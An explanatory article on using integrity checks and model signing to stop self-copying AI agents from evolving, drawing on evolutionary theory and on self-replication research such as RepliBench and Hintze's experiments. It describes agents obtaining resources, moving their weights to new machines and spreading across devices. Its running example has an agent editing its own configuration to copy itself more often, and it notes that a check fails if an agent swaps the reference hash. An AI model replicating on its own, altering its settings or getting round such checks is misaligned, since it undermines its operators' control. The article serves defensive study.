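# Preventing Heritable Variation Among Self-Copying AI Agents Through Integrity Checks

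## How AI agents copy themselves and what an integrity check is

An AI agent is a language model together with the prompts, memory, tools and program code that let it act over many steps, for example to answer a company's mail or write software. An agent can start a new instance of itself, copy its files to another machine or train a successor, and the new agent can do the same. An agent and its descendants form a lineage. When members of a lineage differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer successors because of them, the lineage can evolve much as bacteria do, in directions that nobody chose. Integrity checks might prevent this. An integrity check tests whether something still matches an approved reference, and a copy would be allowed to start only if it passed.

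Suppose a shop has an AI agent that answers customers' emails. The agent is built on a freely downloadable model, runs on a rented server, and has permission to buy computing power. When mail piles up before Christmas, it rents a second server and starts a copy of itself there. For the copy to work as the original does, seven things have to be transferred to the second server.

The largest part is the weights, the trained numbers of the model, which take up anywhere from under one gigabyte to many hundreds. The shop has tuned the model to its own products with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies the main ones. (Adapters are small because they store a correction in compressed form. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter might hold two strips of 4,096 by 16, which is 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million.) The system prompt is a standing text instruction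 that the model receives before anything a customer writes. Configuration files set the agent's identity, instructions and habits, and the agent reads them at the start of each session. Its memory holds notes from earlier sessions, such as which customers are waiting for a refund. The tools are the programs it can call, here the mail account and the payment system, with the passwords they need. The scaffolding is the program around the model that feeds it context, runs its tools and stores its memory, and the weights do nothing without it.

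Suppose one line in the configuration file makes the agent start another copy whenever more than 100 emails are waiting. Because replies went out late, the agent changes the 100 to 50 before it copies the file. The agent on the second server has weights identical to its parent's, but it will start copies sooner than its parent did, and those copies will inherit the 50. In evolutionary terms, the edit is a mutation, which is any new heritable difference, whether deliberate or not.

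### Four ways to multiply

The shop's agent copied everything. It could have done less, and what a new agent inherits depends on the route.

For a large model, the easiest way to copy is to start another instance on machines that already hold the weights, because nothing large has to move. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave agents a cluster of servers and the job of keeping response times below 50 milliseconds, and an agent could raise the number of replicas of its own service with a single command. The new instance inherits the weights, the scaffolding and normally the system prompt, and may or may not get the parent's memory. It uses memory and processor time on the machine for as long as it runs. If the parent also writes the child's first instructions, it can pass on a lot more through them.

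Copying the weights to a new machine requires storage and data transfer. A model of 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) fills 52 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, which a one-gigabit connection moves in about seven minutes. Finding a machine with enough memory to run the model is harder, but compression helps. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reduced a one-billion-parameter model from Google to a 768-megabyte file by cutting its numbers to 4 bits, and ran it on a cheap home-automation computer. But rounding changes nearly every number in the file, so a copy that an agent has compressed to fit a smaller machine is already a variant, though probably a mild one.

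An agent can also send only its configuration files, which then guide whatever model runs at the destination. These files take up a few kilobytes and contain the agent's identity, instructions and habits, which for some agents are most of what distinguishes them from others. Because the weights aren't copied, parent and offspring may run on different models.

Fine-tuning a successor means training the parent's weights further on a chosen set of examples, which the parent may have written or picked. The successor keeps most of the parent's abilities and adds whatever the examples teach. Training a small adapter takes perhaps a few hours on one graphics processor, while retraining all the weights of a big model takes a large cluster. Because fine-tuning is meant to change the weights, comparing them with the parent's file will always show a mismatch, so this check alone cannot distinguish a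 good successor from a bad one.

Hendrycks (2023) uses an even looser sense of inheritance in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It includes agents imitating earlier agents, and developers reusing datasets, model designs and training environments when they train a new model from scratch.

### How close agents are to replicating on their own

An agent that starts instances on its owner's cluster is doing ordinary work, but replication becomes a safety problem when the agent can get onto new machines and stay there without anyone's help. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) splits that ability into four parts: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running for long periods. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than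 even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that providers run on new customers and to set up copies that lasted. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the benchmark, did not claim that a model able to pass every component task could complete the whole chain.

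Models have since completed the chain, under easy conditions. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported experiments at the AI company Anthropic on cheap household devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes one in which the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, none of which could have held it alone. According to Saxton, it ran at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so it would take most of an hour to write a page or two. Another experiment tested whether models could spread across a simulated network of eight Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, set up a working model on all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters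 or fewer managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think replicators built on them would double in number every few days.

The spreading test gave the models favorable conditions. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no password. According to Saxton, the researchers agree about the passwords, call their results an upper bound for that reason, and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The experiments are therefore decent evidence about whether a model can install itself on unfamiliar hardware, but weak evidence about whether it could break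 into defended machines, and they provide no evidence about whether it would try unprompted.

A smaller result in the same study may matter more for heritable variation. The researchers let small models write notes that later copies could read. Nolan reports that first-generation copies managed the setup task 45% of the time and that some later generations reached 84%. Later copies did better because of text that earlier copies had written, which doesn't require any change to the weights.

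Models also help build their successors. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August 2026, up from none in February, with people still supervising.

### Three conditions for evolution

Copying alone, however fast, is not evolution. The usual statement of what else it takes comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whom Godfrey-Smith, in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, quotes. The members of a population have to vary. The variation has to be at least partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. And different variants have to leave different numbers of offspring. Nothing here mentions genes, and Hendrycks applies the same conditions to AI agents, which in his view meet all of them easily. (He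 also argues, more contentiously, that competition will take the process out of human hands.)

The shop's agents show how the conditions work together. Let p be the share of agents whose configuration file has the 50 in it, A the average number of copies that each of them leaves, B the average for agents with the original 100, and M the average over everybody. If copies inherit the setting exactly and each generation replaces the last, the simplest model of selection, which biologists call the replicator dynamics, gives

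change in p per generation = p(1 − p)(A − B) / M

With A at 3, B at 2 and one agent in a hundred carrying the 50, the share of agents carrying it rises to about 1.5% after one generation. The ratio of 50s to 100s grows by half every generation, so the 50s are in the majority after twelve generations, or half a day at one generation an hour.

Without variation, p is 0 or 1, so the product p(1 − p) is zero and the share does not change. Without differential reproduction, A equals B, and the change is again zero. The formula assumes inheritance, so removing that condition means changing the setup so that every new copy takes its threshold from a master file instead of from its parent. The agents with a threshold of 50 still leave more offspring, but those offspring start with 100 like all the others and do not inherit the advantage.

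Godfrey-Smith adds that the three conditions are not always enough to produce evolution. In one of his examples, a population has two large and two small individuals. The large ones leave more offspring, but one of those offspring is small, so the next generation again has two of each. Such cases complicate predicting evolution but not preventing it, because evolution cannot happen if any of the three conditions is missing.

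Variation is an easier condition for engineers to target than differential reproduction or inheritance. Differential reproduction would be hard to abolish, because operators want more copies of whatever works and because models already differ in how often they copy themselves. In the load-balancing test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 created 20 replicas over ten trials and Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct created 66 for the same job. A smaller model, Qwen3-8b, created 27 with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and 38 with it off. With only ten trials, the second gap could be partly luck, but it suggests that a setting can alter how often an agent copies itself. Even if all agents reproduced equally, inherited changes could still accumulate without selection, a process called drift. Inheritance can't be removed from copying, because an agent that passes nothing on has not made a copy.

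That leaves variation, which integrity checks are meant to prevent. Even a check that only keeps variants rare slows selection, because the speed of change in the formula scales with p(1 − p), a measure of how mixed the population is. But a rule that every agent must be identical would quickly conflict with people's demand for variation. Hendrycks points out that users will fine-tune general models for their own needs, and that a group of specialised agents can outperform a uniform one.

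### Four kinds of evidence about a copy

The shop's owner wants to know whether the new agent on the second server is the agent they approved. Software engineers have four standard tools for questions like this, and each tool checks something different.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from a file. The common procedure SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the owner can check whether two files are the same by comparing 64 hexadecimal characters instead of 52 gigabytes. The comparison shows only whether the files match exactly, so a harmless rounding difference fails it just as a sabotaged model does. It also covers only the files that somebody thought to include. The weights on the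 second server would pass, and only a hash of the configuration file would reveal the 50.

The owner needs a reference hash to compare with, but an attacker who can swap the file may also be able to swap the reference. A signature addresses this problem. The approver uses a secret key to compute the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that hash. The signature doesn't show whether the approver looked carefully or still has sole control of the key.

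Attestation is signed evidence of what software and data a machine has loaded. A correctly signed file on the disk does not provide this evidence, because the machine may have loaded a different file. Attestation usually relies on hardware. A chip records hashes of the software as it loads and signs the record with a key that the machine's own software cannot read. Someone can then remotely check the record against a list of approved hashes before trusting the machine with work or passwords. For an agent, the record has to include the model's files as well as the operating system, which takes deliberate engineering.

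A signed file that runs may still have been made from inputs other than the declared ones. A build is the process that turns inputs into a finished file, and a reproducible build gives bit-identical output whenever anyone repeats the same steps on the same inputs. A second party can therefore check a file by repeating its build and comparing hashes. To check a fine-tuned successor this way, they would rerun the training using the parent's weights, the declared training examples and the declared settings. If the results match, the declared inputs and settings do produce that successor. If an agent had added a few hundred undeclared examples to the training data, the rebuilt weights should come out different.

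## Why exact copies do not evolve

Hashes, signatures, attestation and reproducible builds can at best establish that a copy is exact. Exact copying stops new variants from arising, but it does not remove variants that already exist and can even make selection among them more effective.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a simple formula for how far a population shifts in one generation:

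R = h²S

S is the selection differential: the average of some trait among the individuals that reproduce (counting each one once per offspring) minus its average in the whole population. R is the response to selection, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from inherited differences, and it lies between 0 and 1. (The square is a historical leftover, and h² is a single quantity.)

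Each of the shop's email agents starts a copy when a certain number of emails are waiting. Suppose this threshold averages 90 across the population, but 80 when each agent is counted once per copy it made, because agents with low thresholds copy themselves more. S is then −10. If copies inherit their parents' thresholds exactly, h² is 1 and the next generation averages 80. If the differences all come from temporary settings on particular servers, which copies do not inherit, h² is 0 and the average stays at 90. If half the variation is inherited and half is not, h² is 0.5 and the average falls to 85.

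Exact copying reduces h² to 0 only if all the agents descend from one original. Their files are then identical, and they reproduce at different rates only because of their circumstances. For example, an agent on a busy server may start five copies while an agent on a quiet one starts none. S can be large, but the copies inherit none of the difference, so R is 0. If the agents descend from several different originals, exact copying pushes h² towards 1, because every copy inherits all the traits that distinguish its original from the others.

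Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, prefers a more general formula, Price's equation:

change in the average of a trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. Covariance depends on how much two quantities vary as well as how closely they are related, so narrowing the spread of a trait weakens selection even where the trait predicts reproduction perfectly. Yudkowsky imagines a microscopic machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and then acquires a heritable defect that shortens the copying time to 999.99999 seconds. The defect is an advantage, but if the machines double in number at each copying, the defective ones would need about 3,000 years to double relative to the rest.

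### Selection among approved versions

Suppose a company has approved three versions of an agent, and every new copy must match one of their three hashes. An agent of version A leaves 2 copies per generation on average, one of version B leaves 2.2, and one of version C leaves 2.5. *Fruit of Preterition* gives the form of the selection formula that is easiest to use with more than two variants: a type's new share is its old share times w / w̄, where w is the type's average number of copies and w̄ is the average across all agents. If C starts as one agent in a hundred, the shares change as follows.

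| Generation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 73.4% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 37.9% | 25.5% | 36.6% |
| 30 | 8.5% | 14.9% | 76.6% |
| 40 | 1.1% | 5.1% | 93.8% |

The population went from mostly A to nearly all C, even though every copy passed its check and no file changed. Whoever approved C probably did so for reasons other than how often it copies itself. The average number of copies per agent rises from about 2.02 towards 2.5 but cannot exceed it, because no approved version makes more copies and exact copying never produces a new version.

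*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) uses two terms from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Replicators that multiply and pass on their traits without varying are only "units of selection". They become "units of evolution" when inheritance is inexact.

Selection among a fixed set of versions can still do harm. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader describes self-replicating machines that keep copying until a separate circuit shuts them off. A single machine whose offspring lack the circuit is enough to start runaway growth. Yudkowsky was explaining complex adaptations, which need many rounds of mutation and selection, but a dangerous increase in copying may need only one round of selection on an existing variant. For approved agents, the number of versions in circulation therefore matters as well as the exactness of each copy. An operator could retire old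 versions promptly, or assign versions to new agents in fixed proportions so that an agent's version no longer depends on its parent's.

Chance also limits selection. *Fruit of Preterition* explains that luck in who reproduces outweighs small differences in fitness, and that the smaller the population, the larger a difference must be for selection to act on it reliably. A 1% advantage that matters a great deal among a million agents matters little among thirty.

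### How much error a lineage can carry

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how inaccurate copying can become before selection stops working. His model has a best variant, the master sequence, with L sites (letters of DNA, or bits of a file). Each site has a probability u of coming out wrong in a copy, independently of the others. The master makes σ times as many copies as the average mutant. The probability that a copy is exact is then

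Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

and the master can maintain itself only if Qσ is greater than 1, or approximately

uL < ln σ

The product uL is the expected number of errors per copy. Above a limit called the error threshold, mutants appear faster than selection removes them, and the master sequence disappears among the variants. If the master copies itself twice as fast as the mutants, the threshold is ln 2, or about 0.69 errors per copy. If it copies itself ten times as fast, the threshold is about 2.3.

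Staying below the threshold does not prevent evolution, which happens at error rates between zero and the threshold. Bacteria are very near zero. According to the National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator*, they miscopy about one nucleotide in 10^9. Their genomes have around 5 million nucleotides, so uL is about 0.005 and roughly 199 of 200 copies are exact. Bacteria still evolve resistance to antibiotics because there are so many of them.

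A large weight file can also accumulate copying errors if nobody checks it. One terabyte is 8×10^12 bits. If each copying operation leaves 10^-15 undetected errors per bit (real rates depend on the hardware), the expected number of errors is 0.008 per copy, which is about the mutation rate of a bacterial lineage. A chain of 1,000 successive copies, each made from the last, would then accumulate about 8 flipped bits. If the operator instead makes all 1,000 copies directly from the original, about 8 of them would have one flipped bit each, and the errors would not accumulate.

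But those flips would rarely produce changes that selection could favor. At 16 bits per number, the file holds 500 billion weights. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a number changes it by less than 1%, which is unlikely to affect the model's behavior. Flipping one of the bits that set the number's scale can multiply it by an enormous factor and may ruin the model. Very few flips would have an effect between these extremes and also make the agent copy itself more. The deliberate edit from 100 to 50 in the shop's configuration file increased copying on the first attempt.

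A SHA-256 check removes almost all accidental mutations. The probability that a randomly altered file has the same hash as the original is about 2^-256, or 10^-77. If a computer had tested a billion damaged copies every second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one had passed would be below 10^-50. These odds apply only to accidental changes, not to an agent that swaps the reference hash or skips the check.

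### Catching errors and repairing them

A hash detects an error without showing where it is, so the system rejects the bad copy and makes another. In evolutionary terms, this makes every mutation lethal. At 0.008 expected errors per copy, about one copy in 125 fails, so a successful copy takes 1.008 attempts on average. Recopying works only while a good source exists. If the parent's own file has decayed on its disk, every copy fails, and the parent can have no successors until it gets a clean file from somewhere else.

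Correction repairs the file. The simplest method is to store the file three times and, for each bit, take the value that at least two of the versions share. A bit is then wrong only if it flips in two versions. At the same assumed error rate, the probability of this is about 3×10^-30 per bit, or 2.4×10^-17 for the whole terabyte. This method triples the storage needed. Error-correcting codes, which add check bits instead of whole duplicates, give comparable protection with much less storage.

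A correcting system restores whatever the majority of the stored versions contain. If an agent edits one of three versions, the system uses the other two to undo the edit. But if the agent edits the file before storing it three times, all three versions contain the edit, and the system preserves it just as it would have preserved the original. A careful operator therefore corrects the file first and then compares its hash with an approved one.

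Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, extends this reasoning to millions or billions of years. They ask whether an institution run by AI systems at least as capable as humans could preserve a detailed set of values for that long, and conclude that storing the values would be relatively easy. The chance that random damage changes a majority of copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. For long messages, the noisy-channel theorem from information theory shows that a small constant factor of extra storage can make the probability of error arbitrarily low. Errors can also build up over many steps of a calculation. Running each step several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common result prevents this, and the total work for w operations grows only in proportion to w log w.

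These results assume that errors occur independently. An earthquake or a meteor can damage every bit in a building at once, so the three recommend keeping copies in distant places and replacing each one as it fails. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the information.

Forethought is less sure that a system with perfectly stored values would keep acting on them. An AI system has to learn new facts and adjust to new situations, and if its values are spread through many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, this learning might shift them. Forethought suggests remedies such as resetting systems often to a well-tested state, starting a fresh copy of the original to judge difficult cases, and taking a majority vote among systems with slightly different experiences. Voting removes random drift, but it won't correct a change if the same experience moves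 all the voters in the same direction. Frequent resets protect a copied agent better, because a new instance that starts from the approved files inherits nothing from its parent's experience unless the parent passes on its memory.

### Replicators built to be unable to evolve

Around 2000, people who expected machines to be able to build copies of themselves molecule by molecule were already trying to design them so that they could not evolve. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, which came out of a 1999 workshop on nanotechnology, discourage evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems and call for any replicated information to be error-free. They recommend that a machine carrying its own building instructions encrypt them so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint.

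Freitas and Merkle, who helped to draft these rules, want designers to actively avoid evolvability. They suggest a checksum, a short number computed from the instructions, that must be correct before construction can continue. A machine with altered instructions would fail the check and then stop building, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. They also prefer machines that receive their instructions by broadcast and carry none of their own. The software equivalent is to make every new agent read its settings from a master file.

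Freitas and Merkle are confident partly because ordinary machines are brittle. Most small changes to a human design break it, whereas living things evolved through a long series of small changes and tolerate many of them. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, who concluded that building a self-replicating system out of nanomachinery "does not entail building a system capable of evolution". They also quote Yudkowsky's warning that "Error tolerance is the root of all evolvability". Neural networks tolerate changes more as living things do. For example, a model usually still works after compression to 4 bits. A hash check makes the file brittle even though the network is not.

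Freitas and Merkle also consider errors that pass from one generation to the next while the blueprint stays perfect. For example, a badly made robot arm might build more arms with the same fault. They compare such errors to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change to DNA. Yudkowsky thought these errors would hardly matter in nanomachines, because a faulty arm is unlikely to speed up copying by much. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because an agent with perfect weights can write a note that leads its successor to write the same note, and one line of text can easily change how often an agent copies itself.

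Under two more of their rules, replicators become less safe as they gather information from more diverse sources and as they pass more versatile memories to their offspring. Today's agents do both when they browse the web and leave notes for their next instances.

### The dispute over unchanging replicators

Perry Metzger had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely, because he thought limited resources and competing replicators were enough to guarantee it. He compared getting rid of it to "trying to get rid of gravitation". Yudkowsky replied that cumulative evolution requires variation, inheritance and differential reproduction to all be strong and last through many generations, with a large part of the population replaced frequently. Engineers could remove several of these conditions.

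People in online forums have continued to debate whether error-correcting codes are enough to prevent evolution. Some argue that they are, because computers can achieve near-perfect copying with few resources, which natural organisms never did, and a designed replicator does not need random mutations to improve. Others reply that a replicator that cannot change also cannot adapt to new parasites or a new environment, and must spend resources on checking its copies, so rivals that mutate would eventually displace it. A further objection is that error correction protects stored bits, while a system's behavior also depends on everything those bits interact with.

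The argument from competition is weaker than it looks when one operator controls the agents. A company can improve identical agents by approving a new version and replacing the old one, and computing a hash takes very little computation compared with running a large model. The argument is much stronger if unchecked copies compete with checked ones, because the rule must then hold for copies that nobody supervises. The objection about stored bits is the most serious one for language-model agents, because so much of their behavior depends on text they pick up as they work.

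Both sides also make an assumption that researchers can test, about whether selection favors accurate copying or the ability to change.

### Networks that copy their own descriptions

Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, built a population of 1,000 small networks, called SeRANNs, and followed it for 6,000 generations. Each network had a 100-bit genome describing its design. It learned to recognize handwritten digits, and how well it did so determined how many offspring it left. It also learned to copy its own genome, and its copying mistakes became mutations. Offspring inherited the design but learned their weights from scratch.

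One inherited setting determined how much of each network's training went to copying and how much to recognizing digits, so the mutation rate could evolve. The rate fell from between 2 and 7 mutations per copy at the start to 0.04, a 175-fold drop by Shvartzman and Ram's calculation. Some mutations that improved copying spread even though they made the networks slightly worse at recognizing digits. But the mutation rate never reached zero, and the population kept adapting.

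### Hintze's experiments with language models

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked which ways of reproducing would let a language model evolve, and compared five.

| Way of reproducing | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | Copying a file | Replicates but cannot evolve |
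| Retraining from a text genome | The genome | Mistakes in writing it out | Training a small model | Improves under selection |
| Using the weights as the genome | The weights | Random changes during copying | Copying a file | Dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
| Teaching a new model | The genome and part of the knowledge | Mistakes in writing | Billions of tokens, days of processor time | Genome nearly exact, knowledge partial |
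| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run | Untested |

Other researchers had already shown agents copying their own weight files. Hintze classed this as replication without evolution because, under the breeder's equation, a population with no heritable variation does not respond to selection. He therefore concentrated on copying methods that allow errors.

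In the second way, the genome is a Python program of a few thousand characters. A model writes out the program when it receives the prompt "Let there be life!", and a sealed-off environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs it. The program builds a new model and trains it to recite the same text. The box then prompts the new model, and the cycle starts again. Language models choose each character at random according to computed probabilities, so they occasionally produce an unlikely character, which is a mutation in the genome.

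The first ancestor had 1.2 million parameters and a genome of 1,791 bytes. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring were exact copies, an error rate of about one byte in 5,000. All the mutations were lethal. One of them made the program save its model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", a name the box did not look for. To test whether harmless mutations would be inherited, Hintze added comments that the program copies but never runs. In one offspring the word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its children carried the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

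#### Selection for better copying

For the main evolution experiment, Hintze deliberately built a poor copier. Its genome contained 48 short lines, called genes, that set the model's size and how it trained, so mutations could change the model gradually. Each member of a population of 100 had the same amount of computing for training itself and producing offspring. The ancestor had enough to produce 24 offspring, but its copy fidelity, the share of offspring that are exact copies, was only 5.5%. This gave about 1.3 exact copies per parent, barely enough to replace it. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 could reproduce, roughly as expected so close to an error threshold.

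Two mutations then spread through the population. Each deleted a line break, which merged two genes into one unreadable line and disabled both. The first mutation made the model wider and the second raised its learning rate, so it memorized its genome better. After 16 generations, copy fidelity was 92%, and all 88 members that could still reproduce had inherited both mutations.

Selection therefore reduced the supply of new variation, as it had in SeRANN. This held because Hintze counted offspring that could themselves reproduce. In an earlier run, parents were chosen by how few resources their training used. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, so the population was extinct one generation later.

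#### Drift in whatever selection ignores

Hintze next gave the replicators extra content and followed three single lineages. One carried 100 facts in question-and-answer form, which the model could recall but didn't need to reproduce. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had mutated, including a question that had become "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" The lineage answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

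A second lineage carried a short story. Selection for accurate and efficient copying reduced the resources needed per copy more than 20,000-fold, while the story shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 and lost its title. The third lineage carried a 64-letter controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and selection depended only on the game score. The controller played perfectly after 107 steps. Meanwhile, a mutation doubled the resources needed for copying, and the part of the program that varied the controller could no longer write three of its twelve letters.

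These are single lineages of tiny models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to large ones. The pattern still shows a risk of relying on testing, because a lineage selected for doing its job can keep doing it while unrelated properties decay, possibly including safety habits that nobody tests. A hash check on the whole genome would have rejected all 26 altered facts.

#### Populations that stopped mutating

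When Hintze made the weights themselves the genome, each organism expressed a program that copied its weights and changed a few at random. The models had 10,761 weights, so the highest of the four mutation rates, 1 in 10,000, changed about one weight per copy. Hintze ran 100 populations at each rate for up to 5,000 generations, and the block-catching game again determined reproduction.

At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage to the copying program accumulated faster than selection could remove it. At every rate, the average game score among organisms that could still reproduce rose from 50% to at most 57 to 60%, then stalled. Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a change that arose independently inserted a "#" into the line of the program that altered the weights. Python ignores the rest of a line after that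 character, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. These populations had an advantage because none of their offspring had a new lethal mutation. When Hintze gave offspring identical to their parents a fitness of zero, all 80 further populations died out.

For the forum dispute, this result is evidence that unchanging replicators can beat mutating ones, at least for a while and in a stable environment. The experiment did not test whether unchanging replicators lose in the long run, because the populations never faced a new task or a parasite. The result also depended on blind mutations that mostly changed the copying machinery. The block-catching lineage did much better because it varied only its controller. An agent that edits a line in its configuration file is more like that lineage, because the edit is targeted and leaves the copying machinery intact. Self-editing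 agents therefore cannot be relied on to stop mutating on their own.

#### Teaching a real language model

The largest experiment used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model with 600 million parameters. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, far too many for it to recite to a successor. Hintze therefore had it generate new text and trained an untrained network of the same design to match its predictions on that text. The new network also learned to recite a genome, the program that carries out this teaching.

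The parent passed on its genome well but its knowledge poorly. Once the new model had trained on about 1 billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked, and many were exact. After 2 billion tokens, it had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks, and it matched its parent least on text unlike what the parent writes unprompted. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41%, although a straight line fits the measurements equally well.

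Making such a copy takes about two days on a rented data-center processor, or three on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that training 100 better copies on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. The experiment covered only one full generation, so the further loss expected in later generations has not been observed. For now, an agent would produce far more capable successors by copying its weights.

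#### What remains untested

Writing a self-replicating genome required a capable model, but no particular one. Given a description of the box, five of nine leading models wrote a genome whose offspring also reproduced, as did two open models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally did. The models that could write a replicator were thus much larger than those Hintze had the resources to copy by teaching.

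That gap does not protect against the fifth way of reproducing, in which an agent copies its weights, fine-tunes the copy on a set of texts, and passes those texts on as well. The copy starts with all its parent's abilities, the changes need not be blind, and each generation requires only one fine-tuning run. Hintze discusses this possibility but does not test it. Other researchers have built parts of such a system, including models that write their own fine-tuning data, but Hintze knew of no experiment in which training texts are inherited, mutated and selected over generations.

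## Signing model weights and checking them before a copy starts

Software already exists that could check a successor's weights before it starts. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops free security tools, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models in April 2025. In June it published the tool's file format as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

Model signing was designed for a more ordinary problem than self-copying agents. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it. In between, the model often sits on a public download site, where nothing indicates that the uploaded files match the ones training produced.

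### From files to a signed list

A large model usually comes as a directory of files. Most of the bytes are weights, and smaller files describe the network's layout and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The signing tool computes a hash of each file and lists every file's path and hash in a manifest. It then signs the manifest, leaving the model's own files unchanged. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the result is a separate small file containing the manifest, the signature and whatever a recipient needs to check it, such as a certificate.

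If each file had its own signature, someone could combine the weights from one signed release with the tokenizer from another, and every file would pass. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason to sign the whole list of file hashes at once. A single hash over the entire model would also prevent this, but *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends separate hashes for all but small models. A computer can calculate separate hashes in parallel, and a user who needs only some of the files can check only those.

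To verify a model, the tool first checks the signature on the manifest. It then rehashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest. A single mismatch fails the whole model. Red Hat demonstrated this on a two-billion-parameter model from IBM. The signed model passed, but deleting the file that describes its layout caused the tool to report "Signature mismatch".

The user also has to tell the tool whose signature to expect, because an impostor can produce a valid signature with their own key. In PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, a security company edited an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Google (2023) argued that with signing, such a model would either fail verification or lead back to the attacker. This only helps users who compare the signer with the one they expected.

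### Keys, identities and public logs

In key-based signing, the approver distributes the public key either alone or inside a certificate, in which an organization the recipient already trusts vouches for the key's owner. The approver must protect the secret key for as long as anyone relies on it.

Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys through what is called keyless signing. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, so a recipient can confirm that the named account signed the model even after the certificate has expired.

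The log is append-only, meaning its operator cannot alter or delete old entries without leaving evidence. Each signed model comes with a proof that its entry is in the log. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so a proof from a log of a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte.

If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, a log of signatures lets the company find the entry, but only if someone looks for it. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its version of the tool, therefore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. For self-copying agents, such a log would list every variant approved under the logged identities, but not how many copies of each existed, because one signature covers any number of exact copies. If copies doubled every hour and the owner discovered an unauthorized approval after twelve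 hours, one copy could already have become 4,096.

### Speed and current use

The checking program has to read and hash every byte of the model before each start. Sigstore published timings from a single run of an early version of the tool on Falcon-7B, a 14-gigabyte model. A server with 48 virtual processors verified it in 11.8 seconds with one hashing method, and in 1.8 seconds with another that split the files into one-gigabyte pieces and hashed them in parallel. A small machine with two virtual processors took about two minutes with either method. At these rates, a 52-gigabyte model would take between 7 seconds and 8 minutes to verify, compared with 7 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection.

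Graphics processors can hash model weights much faster than ordinary processors. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. Their program for graphics processors was up to 269 times faster with SHA-3 and up to about 52 times faster with SHA-256, for which many ordinary processors have special instructions.

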